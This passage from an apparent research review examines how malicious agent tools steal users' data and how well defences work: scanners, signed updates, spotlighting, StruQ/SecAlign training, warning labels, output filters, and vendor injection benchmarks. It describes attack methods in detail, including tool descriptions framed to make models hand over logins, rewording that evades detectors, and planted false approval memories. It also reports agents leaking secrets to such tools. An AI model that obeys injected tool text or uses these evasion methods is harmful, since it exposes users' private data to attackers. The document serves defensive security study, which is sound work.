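The numbers for these defences in the February 2025 preprint differ from those in the published version. In the preprint, DAST leaves an ASR_Theft of 1.2% on ToolBench, 0.0% on ToolEyes and 3.5% on AutoGen. The starting figures show that Jiang and colleagues counted only theft of the victim tool's outputs in that version, while the published table averages theft of outputs and theft of inputs.

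The difference matters for the paper's own example, the trip to Tokyo, because the hotel login is an input to Book_Hotel. The preprint's defence table therefore contains no evidence about the theft of that login. The attacker still obtained the outputs in 33.6% of attacks on ToolEyes, so the table's 0.0% there does not mean complete protection.

For ToolBench, the published paper reports results for the two kinds of theft separately and compares DAST with two other defences, DeepWukong and GPT-Eliezer. DeepWukong uses a graph neural network, a model that works on networks of connected items, to look for abnormal function calls and data transfers in a tool's code. The researchers used it to search for variables that contained attack commands. GPT-Eliezer uses a language model to check whether an agent's memory has been poisoned, with prompts that the researchers wrote by hand for this kind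 of theft. All values are percentages.

| Defence on ToolBench | Inputs stolen (TSR) | Inputs stolen unseen | Outputs stolen (TSR) | Outputs stolen unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| DAST | 50.5 | 13.4 | 61.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepWukong | 53.0 | 17.5 | 60.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-Eliezer | 66.4 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 61.0 |

DAST and DeepWukong performed almost equally. The attacker obtained the data in 55.9% of attacks with DAST and 56.5% with DeepWukong, averaged over inputs and outputs. The paper's lowest figures for unseen theft are slightly too low to be correct. It reports that 61.3% of attacks stole outputs with DAST and only 59.3% showed on the screen, so at least 2.0% must have stolen them unseen, but it gives 1.2%. Its figure for DeepWukong is too low for the same reason.

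The methods tied, but they have different requirements. DeepWukong reads the code without running it, so it needs access to the code, which a user who connects to a tool on someone else's server usually doesn't have. The malicious Book_Flight in the study also stores its command as ordinary text in its own code, which makes it easier for a program that looks for suspicious variables to detect. DAST can reveal a command that appears only in the tool's replies, if it appears during the test.

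GPT-Eliezer did much worse, and most of the problem remained by either measure. Like InferCheck, it looks for signs of an attack in the agent's working material. The hand-written prompts may partly explain its weak result, since the researchers report no comparison of different wordings. A current model in the same role might also do better.

### A filter on personal identifiers

The trial on Manus, a commercial agent, unintentionally tested a different kind of defence. Jiang and colleagues say Manus has a mechanism that prevents sensitive information, such as personal identifiers, from being entered into tools. They say this is why the attack succeeded less often on Manus than on LangChain, KwaiAgents and QwenAgent.

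The mechanism did not cover other private information, such as a user's location or business. In the researchers' example, a user planning a trip to Indonesia asks for flights and the weather there. A malicious weather tool obtains the user's home city, and Manus presents the weather at home as helpful extra information for the return trip. Because nothing in the answer looks wrong, a check for irregular text, like the one in InferCheck, would probably let it through.

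Filtering by data type is a reasonable explanation for the difference between Manus and the other systems, but the trial can't confirm it. Jiang and colleagues couldn't switch the filtering off, and Manus also used a different model and had its tools connected differently.

### What the study left out

The three rates cover only runs that contain an attack, so they don't measure how the defences treat honest tools. Jiang and colleagues report neither a false positive rate nor utility. They could have measured both by running the defences on the same 252 tasks without the injected commands. They had already removed the tasks that the systems couldn't finish, so any failure in such a run would have suggested that the defence caused it.

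ParamCheck is likely to raise false alarms. The paper describes a ToolBench tool that checks a user's location. It needs only an identifier and an address, but it has more than ten parameters, including a birth date and a social security number. ParamCheck would presumably flag this tool even though it is not part of an attack, though a cautious user might be glad of the warning. Comparing arguments with earlier ones can also cause false alarms. If the user asks Book_Flight to book a second seat through a partner's account, the new login won't match the old one, and ParamCheck would have to interpret the request to determine that the user intended the change.

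Some tools also have a plausible need for other tools' data. *Les Dissonances* (2025) describes malicious tools presented as guarding against injected commands, checking generated code for security flaws or handling other tools' errors. Models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B chose such tools at relevant points in their tasks. A tool presented as checking the output of Book_Hotel has to receive that output, so a rule against excessive parameters would not flag the parameter that collects it.

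Jia and colleagues point out that making a model more robust to malicious tools often makes it much worse at its tasks. There are no utility figures for InferCheck, ParamCheck or DAST, so it is unknown whether they have the same effect.

Jiang and colleagues call the defences low-cost but do not report how much time or money any of them takes, although they do report that AutoCMD took about eight seconds per tool to write its commands on ToolBench. DAST is used only when someone examines a tool, but GPT-4o must write the tests and the system must do a full run for each one. InferCheck and ParamCheck work during every task, so the time and money they take would grow with use.

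The attack did not adjust to the defences either. AutoCMD is called dynamic because it adapts its commands to the malicious tool, but the researchers trained it before adding any defence and did not retrain it afterwards. By the usual standards of security research, this is a static test. They could have repeated their training procedure, which rewarded theft and concealment, with each defence switched on. They also tested no combination of the defences, and did not try them on LangChain, KwaiAgents or QwenAgent, where the attack had been best at staying hidden.

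The defence experiments tested only AutoCMD, whose malicious tools can have ordinary parameters. It would have been useful to include one of the simpler attacks in the same study, which gives the malicious tool extra parameters for another tool's data, without injecting a command. This attack obtained the data in 39.2% of cases on ToolBench and 60.1% on ToolEyes. ParamCheck's rule about excessive parameters is meant to catch this kind of attack, but the experiments didn't test the rule against it.

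### What became of the ideas

No one seems to have independently retested InferCheck, ParamCheck or DAST, but later researchers have separately developed similar ideas. Like ParamCheck, *ToolMinimize* (2026) targets unnecessary data, but it rewrites the tool call to remove that data, which avoids the problem of a warning arriving after the data has been sent.

More researchers have adopted the approach of running tools to see how they behave. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes automated tests of tools for the Model Context Protocol inside real applications such as Cursor, a code editor. The researchers planted fake secrets and checked whether the model passed them as arguments to a tool with network access. This gives a much clearer criterion than asking GPT-4o to think of abnormal data movements. In the trip example, a tester would plant an invented hotel login and look for it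 in the calls to Book_Flight. The method didn't suit tools that depend on outside resources the testers can't control, and the researchers still checked the results by hand.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports dynamic tests of 414 live internet servers, out of 640 that its researchers had confirmed. The work led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. Testing tools by running them is therefore practical on a large scale, but the researchers were looking for security flaws in the servers, and a server without flaws can still request someone else's password from the model.

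A tool's good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of how its next version will behave. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a harmless tool, lets it pass the installation checks and adds malicious code in a later update. To catch this, DAST would have to test Book_Flight again after every update, and the amount of testing would then depend on how often tools change as well as how many there are.

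## Can a malicious tool be recognised before it is installed?

One way to vet a tool is to test it before anyone relies on it, as DAST does. A marketplace can vet tools before listing them, and a user or employer can vet them before installing them. If vetting worked perfectly, the malicious Book_Flight would never receive the hotel login, because no model would call it. The available scanners examine either a tool's description or its behaviour.

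**Description scanners** read the name and description that a tool presents to the model. Every tool has to supply this text, including one that runs on a stranger's server, so a description scanner can check any tool. However, the description may be false or incomplete.

**Code scanners** examine the program. Static analysis, as in DeepWukong, searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as code that sends the contents of a password file to an outside address. Dynamic analysis runs the tool in a sealed-off environment with an invented user and records what it does in the situations the testers create.

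Remote tools are difficult for both. A remote tool works by sending its arguments to its operator's server, so a remote Book_Flight needs no hidden code to obtain the hotel login. The model only has to include the login as an argument, and no scanner can inspect what the operator's computer then does with it.

### Descriptions that contain no command

Jia and colleagues tested four description scanners on 200 malicious descriptions from ContextLeak and 200 harmless ones. One of them, PromptGuard, is a classifier that Meta trained on a large collection of hostile inputs. Another, DataSentinel, gives a language model an instruction containing a secret key, adds the description, and checks whether the reply contains the key. If the key is missing, the description has probably overridden the instruction. A third, PromptArmor, asks a reasoning model whether the text is malicious.

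The fourth scanner, Ant Group's MCPScan, was built for Model Context Protocol tools. Two of its stages analyse code, and another uses a language model to label a tool's description as malicious, suspect or safe. Jia and colleagues used only the labelling stage, because their test tools contained harmless placeholder code.

The results in the table are percentages. Where there are three figures, they are for tools designed to steal the user's request, the conversation history and the list of installed tools, in that order.

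| Scanner | Malicious descriptions missed | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100, 99, 100 | 2, 1, 2 |
| DataSentinel | 100, 100, 100 | 1, 0, 0 |
| PromptArmor | 100, 97, 98 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MCPScan (description stage) | 100, 100, 100 | 1, 1, 1 |

PromptGuard flagged harmless tool descriptions slightly more often than malicious ones, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that the tool was harmless.

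These scanners look for injected commands, and the malicious descriptions contain none. The descriptions present the private information as necessary for a correct or consistent result, which is also how an honest developer explains a required argument. The model then supplies the information as part of using the tool properly. Agents running on three OpenAI models from 2025 selected the malicious tool for 60–81% of users' requests, and when they did, they passed on the request almost word for word.

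The attack evaded the scanners without adapting to them. Jia and colleagues trained a language model to write the tool descriptions, and rewarded it when an agent chose the tool and handed over the context. They told the model to keep the manipulation implicit, but did not reward it for getting past a particular scanner.

A scanner might do better if it checked whether the tool needs the data it requests, as ParamCheck does. None of the four scanners is built around this check, so the experiment doesn't rule the approach out.

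### Helpful tools that want a little more

*Les Dissonances* tested 66 real tools from the public collections of LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents, to find how many could have their data stolen by a malicious tool of this kind. For each one, a program named Chord generated a malicious tool described as preparing the legitimate tool's input or checking its output. Chord then ran tasks to see whether the agent would use the malicious tool and give it the legitimate tool's data.

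The agent used the malicious companion for 50 of the 66 tools, and the companion obtained data from 48. The researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. This is a generous standard, but the typical success rate was much higher than one in five. They had also narrowed an initial 281 tools to those they could run without a paid account or elaborate set-up. The figures measure how exposed honest tools are and can't be used to estimate how common malicious tools are.

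One of the malicious tools was described as checking a location for a travel agent. It also requested the user's current location, supposedly to catch mistakes such as booking a flight from the wrong city. Even a careful reviewer might accept that reason. The request for extra data can also appear in the description of a single argument, where a scanner that reads only the tool's name and main description would miss it.

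The researchers repeated the attack on ten tools with each of four existing protections switched on: one filtered out unnecessary tools, one marked tool outputs as data, one searched outputs for injected commands, and one removed unneeded data from arguments. Without protection, theft succeeded in 49% of attempts when the malicious tool ran before the honest one and 46% when it ran after. With a protection on, the rates ranged from 50% to 59% when it ran before and from 40% to 61% when it ran after. The researchers attribute the increases to random variation between runs, which is plausible with only ten tools.

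Filtering out unnecessary tools was the most effective way to keep malicious tools out of the task, but it sometimes removed the honest tool as well. A malicious tool could get past the filter with one sentence in its description saying that it was necessary. As in the ContextLeak result, a protection can fail simply because it relies on a tool's description of its own purpose.

### What code scanners catch

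A false description is easier to expose if the code is available. In *MalTool*, Hu and colleagues tested six code scanners on three collections of programs. The first contained 1,300 small malicious programs, the second 5,727 real tools into which the researchers had inserted malicious code, and the third 4,846 presumably harmless tools from 1,147 code repositories. The malicious programs covered 13 behaviours, including theft, deleting files and hijacking the computer's processor.

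The table shows results, in percentages, for the two behaviours that matter most here: sending the tool's arguments to an attacker and sending files from the user's disk. The last column combines the eleven categories of harmless repository that Hu and colleagues report separately.

| Scanner | Argument theft missed, small programs | Argument theft missed, real tools | File theft missed, small programs | File theft missed, real tools | Harmless repositories flagged |
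|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Bandit | 50 | 17 | 65 | 13 | 63 |
| Semgrep | 100 | 63 | 100 | 60 | 17 |
| Tencent A.I.G | 29 | 47 | 24 | 49 | 38 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 5 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 96 | 66 | 13 | 36 | 36 |
| Any of the six | 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 66 |

VirusTotal, which combines many commercial antivirus programs, was almost useless, probably because it relies on recognising known malicious code. Bandit and Semgrep look for risky programming patterns, which harmless tools often contain too. Two of the researchers inspected 200 tools flagged by the combination of all six scanners and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

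Hu and colleagues conclude that existing scanners have limited effectiveness. This is fair across all 13 behaviours, but Cisco's scanner did much better on theft over the network. It caught at least 80% of these thefts and flagged only 7 of the 1,147 harmless repositories. If one repository in 1,000 contained code that steals information over the network, about one in eight of the scanner's alarms would be real, compared with about one in 700 for all six scanners combined.

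The combination nevertheless had the highest accuracy, at 81.4%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because 86% of the test samples were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%.

Cisco's result may also overstate how well its scanner works. The prompt for the small theft programs required each one to contain a function named "exfiltrate_data", a name that a real thief would avoid. The name alone can't explain the result, since the scanner missed 99% of the small programs that used the same function name but saved data to a local file. But the malicious code in both collections was also undisguised, and the researchers put it where it would run every time an agent called the tool.

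A scanner's results also depend on which of its parts are switched on. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of non-malicious servers with security flaws, found that Cisco's product wrongly flagged powerful but legitimate tools because its language-model judge relied on their descriptions. This reliance also made it miss real flaws, which lay in how data moved through the code.

Some malicious behaviour appears only at run time. One MalTool behaviour is downloading a program from the attacker's server. A static scan can find the download but not what the program will do, because the program isn't in the tool's code. Cisco's scanner missed the download itself in 7% of the small programs and 20% of the real tools.

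Tools that leak data only under certain conditions are harder still to recognise. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, wrote 52 releases of working tools with hidden code that leaked data. After they disguised the code, a static scan flagged only one. A trial run of three calls flagged 28, which is a strong argument for running tools as well as reading them. The trial run missed some tools that lay dormant, some that acted only when a document contained a certain marker, and some that kept data from one call and added it to a later request. Longer trials would expose some of these, but a tester can't try every document that a user might open.

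### Tools that change after approval

An update can change a tool's description as well as its code. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a finance team that had approved an outside tool for checking suppliers' bank details. A developer later updated the tool without changing its name or the summary shown to users, but the description the model reads now contained an instruction to attach the last thirty unpaid invoices to each check. The change took effect without another approval. When an analyst asked a routine question about a supplier, the analyst received a normal answer while the invoices went to the attacker.

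Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool becomes malicious after it is installed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, lists several ways this can happen besides a change to the tool's code. The developer can redirect the tool to a different server, switch to a malicious version of a component it depends on, or make a series of small changes that don't look alarming individually. According to the catalogue, current client software does not notify users when a tool's definition changes.

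The simplest remedy is to record the tool description the reviewer approved and compare it with later versions. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that does this by storing a hash of each description, a short string calculated from the text. If the description changes, so does its hash, and the scanner reports the difference. The scanner runs only when the user starts it, so a changed description can be in use until the next scan.

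Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed building the check into the client and adding a signature. A developer signs each tool definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The client then works through these steps:

1. It rejects the definition if the signature is invalid.
2. If it has never seen the tool before, it asks the user to approve it.
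3. If the version number is the one the user approved, it compares hashes and asks again if they differ.
4. If the version is newer, it asks the user to approve the new version.
5. If the version is older, it follows a rule set in advance, which may be to allow, warn or block.
6. After an approval, it stores the new version number and hash for the next comparison.

This would have made the user decide whether to accept the bank-details tool's new description. It also makes impersonating a trusted tool by publishing a copy under the same name much harder. But the user still has to notice what is wrong with the new description, and the ContextLeak descriptions suggest that this can be difficult. Because each approval replaces the previous record, a description can also be changed in small steps that are each approved, unless the reviewer compares it with an earlier version.

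Changes on a remote server are a bigger gap. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the definition include a hash of the server's interface specification, which sets out what the tool accepts and returns. The hash would reveal a new argument, but not that the server had started to keep the logins it already received, since the specification would not change.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature identifies the publisher of a piece of software, but the publisher may be dishonest, or an attacker may have added malicious code to the release. For example, a maintainer signed releases of XZ, a widely used compression tool, that contained a backdoor.

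Aun and colleagues tested their hidden code with signature checks and a pinned key as the only protection. Planted secrets leaked in 114 of 153 runs. In six of those, the agent would have forwarded the same protected data with the honest version of the tool, so the hidden code caused 108 leaks. The experiment assumed that the attacker could publish signed releases, so it did not test whether signing stops impostors.

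This experiment pinned the publisher's key, so the system accepted any update signed with that key. Pinning a reviewed version is stricter, because the system keeps that exact release until someone reviews another. All 52 malicious releases were updates to five servers whose original versions were not malicious, so a user who kept the original versions would have avoided them all.

Staying on an old version also means missing security fixes, which matters given the dozens of vulnerabilities found in live servers. Someone therefore has to review updates promptly, including changes to the components a tool relies on. Version pinning also works only for code the user or employer holds. The operator of a remote tool can replace its code at any time, and the user has no earlier copy to go back to.

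### A first filter

Vetting is still worth doing. It happens once per version instead of at every call, so people have time to investigate its alarms, and a good scanner catches much of the undisguised theft code. An employer can also use tools from fewer strangers, which doesn't require detecting anything. Microsoft recommends keeping a list of approved publishers, naming an owner for every outside server, and enabling only the tools an agent needs. It also advises reviewing changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to the agent's own instructions, which would have given the finance team a chance to stop the theft of its invoices.

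App stores give a reasonable idea of how well vetting tools before installation can work. *Les Dissonances* points out that the vetting of Android and iPhone apps, which is much more mature, still lets some malicious apps through, especially those that use new methods. The paper recommends looking for inconsistencies between a tool's description and its code, as Hu and colleagues independently do. That could expose a flight-booking tool that reads password files. But a tool that claims to need the hotel login and does use it for some plausible check would pass, because its code would match its description.

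Even perfect vetting would leave a model exposed to hostile text from honest tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how systems ask users to approve dangerous actions, assumes that both the server and the host application are honest, and still treats injected commands as a reason a model might call the wrong tool. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner on 1,907 sessions from a test of tampered servers. It had to leave out another 2,068 sessions because the text under test came from sources such as files, web pages and the agent's memory, so there was no server to scan. In the Tokyo example, the honest Search_Site would pass every check described here, whatever a stranger had written on the page it fetched.

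## Can the model be taught, warned or filtered into ignoring the command?

Once Search_Site has fetched a page with an injected command, the command is in the model's context, and the next defence is to make the model disregard it. Developers can mark the outside text, train the model to treat marked text as information, add a written warning, or have a second program read the text first. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls these in-band defences because they work inside the model or in the stream of text that the attacker can write to.

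### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting is the best-known way to mark text. The software marks all the outside text by wrapping it in markers, inserting a special character throughout it, or encoding it. For example, the page about Tokyo might reach the model with carets between its words. In the system prompt (the standing instructions for the model), the developer explains the marking and tells the model not to obey marked text. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detector named Prompt Shields.

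Marking requires no training, but it works only if the model follows the marks. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its tag, so the model may not always do so.

### Training the model to respect the marks

StruQ, short for structured queries, changes the model as well as the text. The software puts the user's request in one slot and outside text in another, separated by reserved markers. It deletes those markers from the outside text so an attacker can't forge them. Developers also train the model further on examples in which the outside text contains an injected command and the correct answer ignores it.

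SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers, one that follows the user's request and one that follows the injected command. The training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta-SecAlign is a strengthened version, available as a ready-made model.

In the Tokyo example, a model trained this way should use the confirmation in Book_Flight's reply and ignore the request for the hotel login. Tool descriptions fit the scheme less well because, although a stranger wrote them, the model can't use tools without letting them influence which tool it calls and which arguments it passes.

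Jia and colleagues tested all three methods on Llama 3 8B, using malicious tool descriptions that ContextLeak had generated to obtain the user's request. They also measured how well each version of the model used tools when only benign ones were installed, with GPT-4o grading the tool-call arguments from 1 to 10.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Malicious tool selected (%) | Correct tool selected, no attack (%) | Argument quality, no attack |
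|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43 | 18 | 3.55 |
| StruQ | 8 | 15 | 2.83 |
| SecAlign | 10 | 17 | 2.57 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 42 | 17 | 3.30 |

StruQ and SecAlign made the model select the malicious tool about four-fifths less often, while Meta-SecAlign made no real difference. When the SecAlign model did select the tool, it passed on much less of the request than the undefended model did, with an edit distance score of 0.13 compared with 0.69.

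The test can't show much more than this, because the underlying model was so poor at using tools. Jia and colleagues trained the attack on simulated users who had three to five legitimate tools each. If the test users had about as many, an agent picking a tool at random would have done at least as well as the undefended model, which scored 18%.

Jia and colleagues conclude that StruQ and SecAlign appear robust mainly because they damage the model's ability to call tools. Argument quality did fall, but correct selections fell by only one to three percentage points, while malicious selections fell by more than 30. The SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign models were equally bad at choosing the correct tool, yet one chose the malicious tool four times as often as the other, a difference that general incompetence doesn't explain.

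The StruQ and SecAlign models may have seldom called any tool, which would protect users for a reason unrelated to security. The paper doesn't report how often each version made a valid call, which would help settle the question. A better test would apply the same training to a competent model, such as Qwen 3.5 9B. Undefended, it chose the correct tool 58% of the time without an attack and the malicious one 82% of the time with one, so either figure could rise or fall measurably after training.

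### Commands that look like part of the job

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested SecAlign against hostile text in a web page, which is closer to the attacks SecAlign was designed for. They put an invented secret in the agent's context, told the agent not to disclose it, and asked for a summary of a page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret when given a clean page and leaked it when given the hostile one.

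GPT-4o resisted all ten types of plainly worded attack. When the researchers presented the same leak as a routine technical step in the task, it leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial with the most effective wordings. All six models in the study are now old, and the agent made only one decision per trial, so the effect of the wording is more informative than the rates, which are a poor guide to current products.

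The researchers then tried defences on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B. The reworded attacks succeeded in 21.2% of trials without a defence, 38.8% when the page had its own input channel, and 32.5% with SecAlign. Neither defence came close to stopping the thefts, but the figures are only weak evidence that the defences made the agent more vulnerable, because each comes from a single run, and two runs of an identical GPT-4o set-up had differed by about 8 percentage points.

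Faulty installation doesn't explain the result. In a control test, the undefended model obeyed a standard injected command in all 20 trials, and the SecAlign model obeyed it in none. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that SecAlign was trained on text tasks, not on agents that guard a secret while calling tools. That limits what the result shows about SecAlign on the tasks it was trained for, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those tasks.

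### Written warnings

The instruction to keep the secret reduced leaks only slightly. In a separate run, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials with the instruction and 38.1% without it. Rahman and Kim then wrote a more thorough version, which listed ways the secret might leak and forbade disclosure "in any form". With that version, GPT-4o leaked the secret in none of 120 trials. When they removed the catch-all phrase but kept the list, it leaked the secret in 48.8% of 80 trials. A developer would be unlikely to predict this difference by comparing the two instructions, so any such warning has to be tested on the model it will be used with.

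Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, attached a warning to the tool itself. Han disguised malicious tools as ordinary ones, such as a tool that reports on the state of a computer. When called, they fetched a command from the attacker's server, ran it and sent back the contents of private files. The warning told the agent to find and read the tool's code before calling it, and to refuse to use the tool if it couldn't. Han tested three agent programs with three Chinese models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, for a total of 180 runs per condition in the main experiments.

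Han separately reports two outcomes that most studies combine. The semantic breach rate is the share of runs in which the agent complied with the malicious tool, whether or not any data leaked. The penetration rate is the share in which private data reached the attacker. When the agent had other ways to complete the task, the label cut the semantic breach rate from 90.6% to 9.4%.

The results were less reassuring when the malicious tool was the only means of completing the task. The label cut the penetration rate, the share of runs in which data reached the attacker, from 100% to 1.7%, but the semantic breach rate was still 35.0%. Most of that gap came from MiniMax-M3, which called the tool in all 60 of its runs. Its data stayed safe only because the model improvised, intercepting the attacker's command so that the tool had nothing to carry out.

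The 1.7% also excludes data that leaked without leaving the machine. In 76.1% of the labelled runs, sensitive information ended up in the conversation, the reply or a file, sometimes because the agent came across it while inspecting the tool's code. Another malicious tool could then obtain that information from the conversation through its arguments.

The content of the label mattered far more than its presence. In a smaller test, the semantic breach rate was 96.7% with filler text of the same length, 86.7% with a label that asked the agent to check only the tool's origin, and 10.0% with the full label. Other text in the context could undo the warning. When Han planted a false memory that the user had already approved the tool, the semantic breach rate with the full label rose from 9.4% to 61.7%. Adding a sentence that described such memories as unverified lowered it to 4.4%.

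The label also reduced calls to a harmless tool with the same name and description, from 92.8% to 51.7% of runs. The agents still completed nearly all of those tasks by running commands on the computer themselves, but that wouldn't work for booking a flight. If Book_Flight ran on a remote server, the agent couldn't read its code and would have to refuse the booking, even if the tool were harmless.

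### Filtering what the tools return

A filter uses a separate classifier to read each tool output before the working model does, so the defence doesn't depend on the working model noticing the attack. If the classifier finds a command, the software can remove the text, alert the model or stop the task. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o mini a list of forms that an instruction to disclose a secret might take, and asked it to judge whether a page contained such an instruction. It flagged the hostile page in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages, although GPT-4o mini had been easier to fool than GPT-4o when acting as the agent.

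The researchers call this an upper bound because they wrote the judge's instructions with these attacks in mind. General-purpose detectors, which were not tailored to the attacks, missed nearly all of ContextLeak's tool descriptions, though those descriptions also contained no overt command.

Anthropic runs classifiers, which it calls probes, on tool results in many of its products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of the probes in coding tasks, in which Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05%, a drop of 78%. The number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell by less, from 31 to 18, so the probes often slowed the attacker without stopping it.

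The test was harsh in that Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. It provides little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because a separate classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

Safeguards made a larger difference for agents that control a web browser. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards may have included blocks on dangerous actions as well as filters on incoming text, so filtering alone may not explain the improvement.

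Rahman and Kim saw a similar contrast with OpenAI's systems. Some of their reworded attacks worked every time on GPT-4o through its programming interface, but none succeeded in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT. They could not tell whether a filter, stricter instructions or a different model was responsible. They also tested only for leaks in ChatGPT's replies, because they did not connect it to a tool that could send data out.

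### What developers report for current models

Anthropic's September card also includes results for models without injection-specific protections, on an enlarged Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. After fifteen attempts, it was 4.1% in tasks that involved controlling a screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the category closest to the Tokyo booking. The most resistant model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it moderately more capable than its predecessor, but that does not necessarily make it more resistant to injection.

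Such figures depend heavily on the attacks in the test. The attack success rate against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts was 2.0% in Anthropic's July card but 4.8% in the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Part of the increase may have occurred because the later test let classifiers divert some of Opus 5's requests to an older model.

OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, which someone types into the chat, from indirect ones, which arrive through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones. That implies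 that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, a modest improvement if the tests were the same. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so their figures don't show whose model is safer.

Outside testers still find weaknesses. The security firm PromptArmor, which shares its name with a detector in the ContextLeak study, built a benchmark of long office tasks in which the attackers' goals include data theft. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but its tasks are closer to office work than a one-page summary is.

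### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If every attempt had the same chance of success p and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

Measured success rates can differ greatly from this formula, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published by The Decoder, describes the test as a benchmark of very strong attacks, while Narisetty and colleagues say it took place in coding environments. VentureBeat gives figures for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, in tasks that involve controlling a screen. The table compares these and the newer results with the success rates expected if attempts were independent. All values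 except the number of attempts are percentages.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 99.2 | 63.0 |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8 | 200 | 100.0 | 78.6 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 15 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The expected figure for Fable 5.1 is rough because a published rate of 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. That range would give between 0.7% and 2.2% after fifteen attempts.

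The gap for Opus 4.5 suggests that some targets were much easier than others. Suppose that each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding on 63% of the test cases and no chance on the other 37%. The overall success rate would be 4.7% with one attempt, 34.1% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Other explanations could fit these three numbers equally well, and a different attack might have succeeded on the resistant cases. But an average can hide a group of tasks on which a persistent attacker is almost certain to succeed. A rate like GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% could mean a small risk on every task or a large risk on a few.

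Rewording an attack can help an attacker more than repeating it. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack on GPT-4o, with success rates from 0% to 100% and an average of 52%. Three independent attempts at the average rate would succeed at least once 89% of the time. An attacker who tried three different versions chosen at random succeeded at least once about 96% of the time, because the attacker never repeated a failed wording.

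### One layer, without a guarantee

Narisetty and colleagues argue that in-band defences can't guarantee anything, because models have no reliable boundary between instructions and data. They argue that no amount of training can ensure that a newly worded attack will fail, and that injected text can also manipulate a filter built from a language model. They cite attacks designed against StruQ and SecAlign that achieved high success rates. They still accept in-band defences as one layer among several, and don't claim that these defences always fail.

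These defences are useful as one layer of protection. Users get them with the model or product and don't have to write rules for each tool. Anthropic also notes that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. An attack that has to get past both the model and a filter is less likely to succeed, but the two failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. They may not be, because a command that looks like an ordinary part of the task may get past both.

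Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who targets many people. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and waits for the owners' agents to summarise it. If the attack works 0.1% of the time, one agent would on average hand over its owner's messages, and the attacker may not care whose they are. Each user's risk would be small, and many people would accept it for the convenience of an agent that books their hotel. A company that runs the agents for millions of customers should expect some thefts, and needs to limit what each one can take.

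## Can each tool call be checked before it runs?

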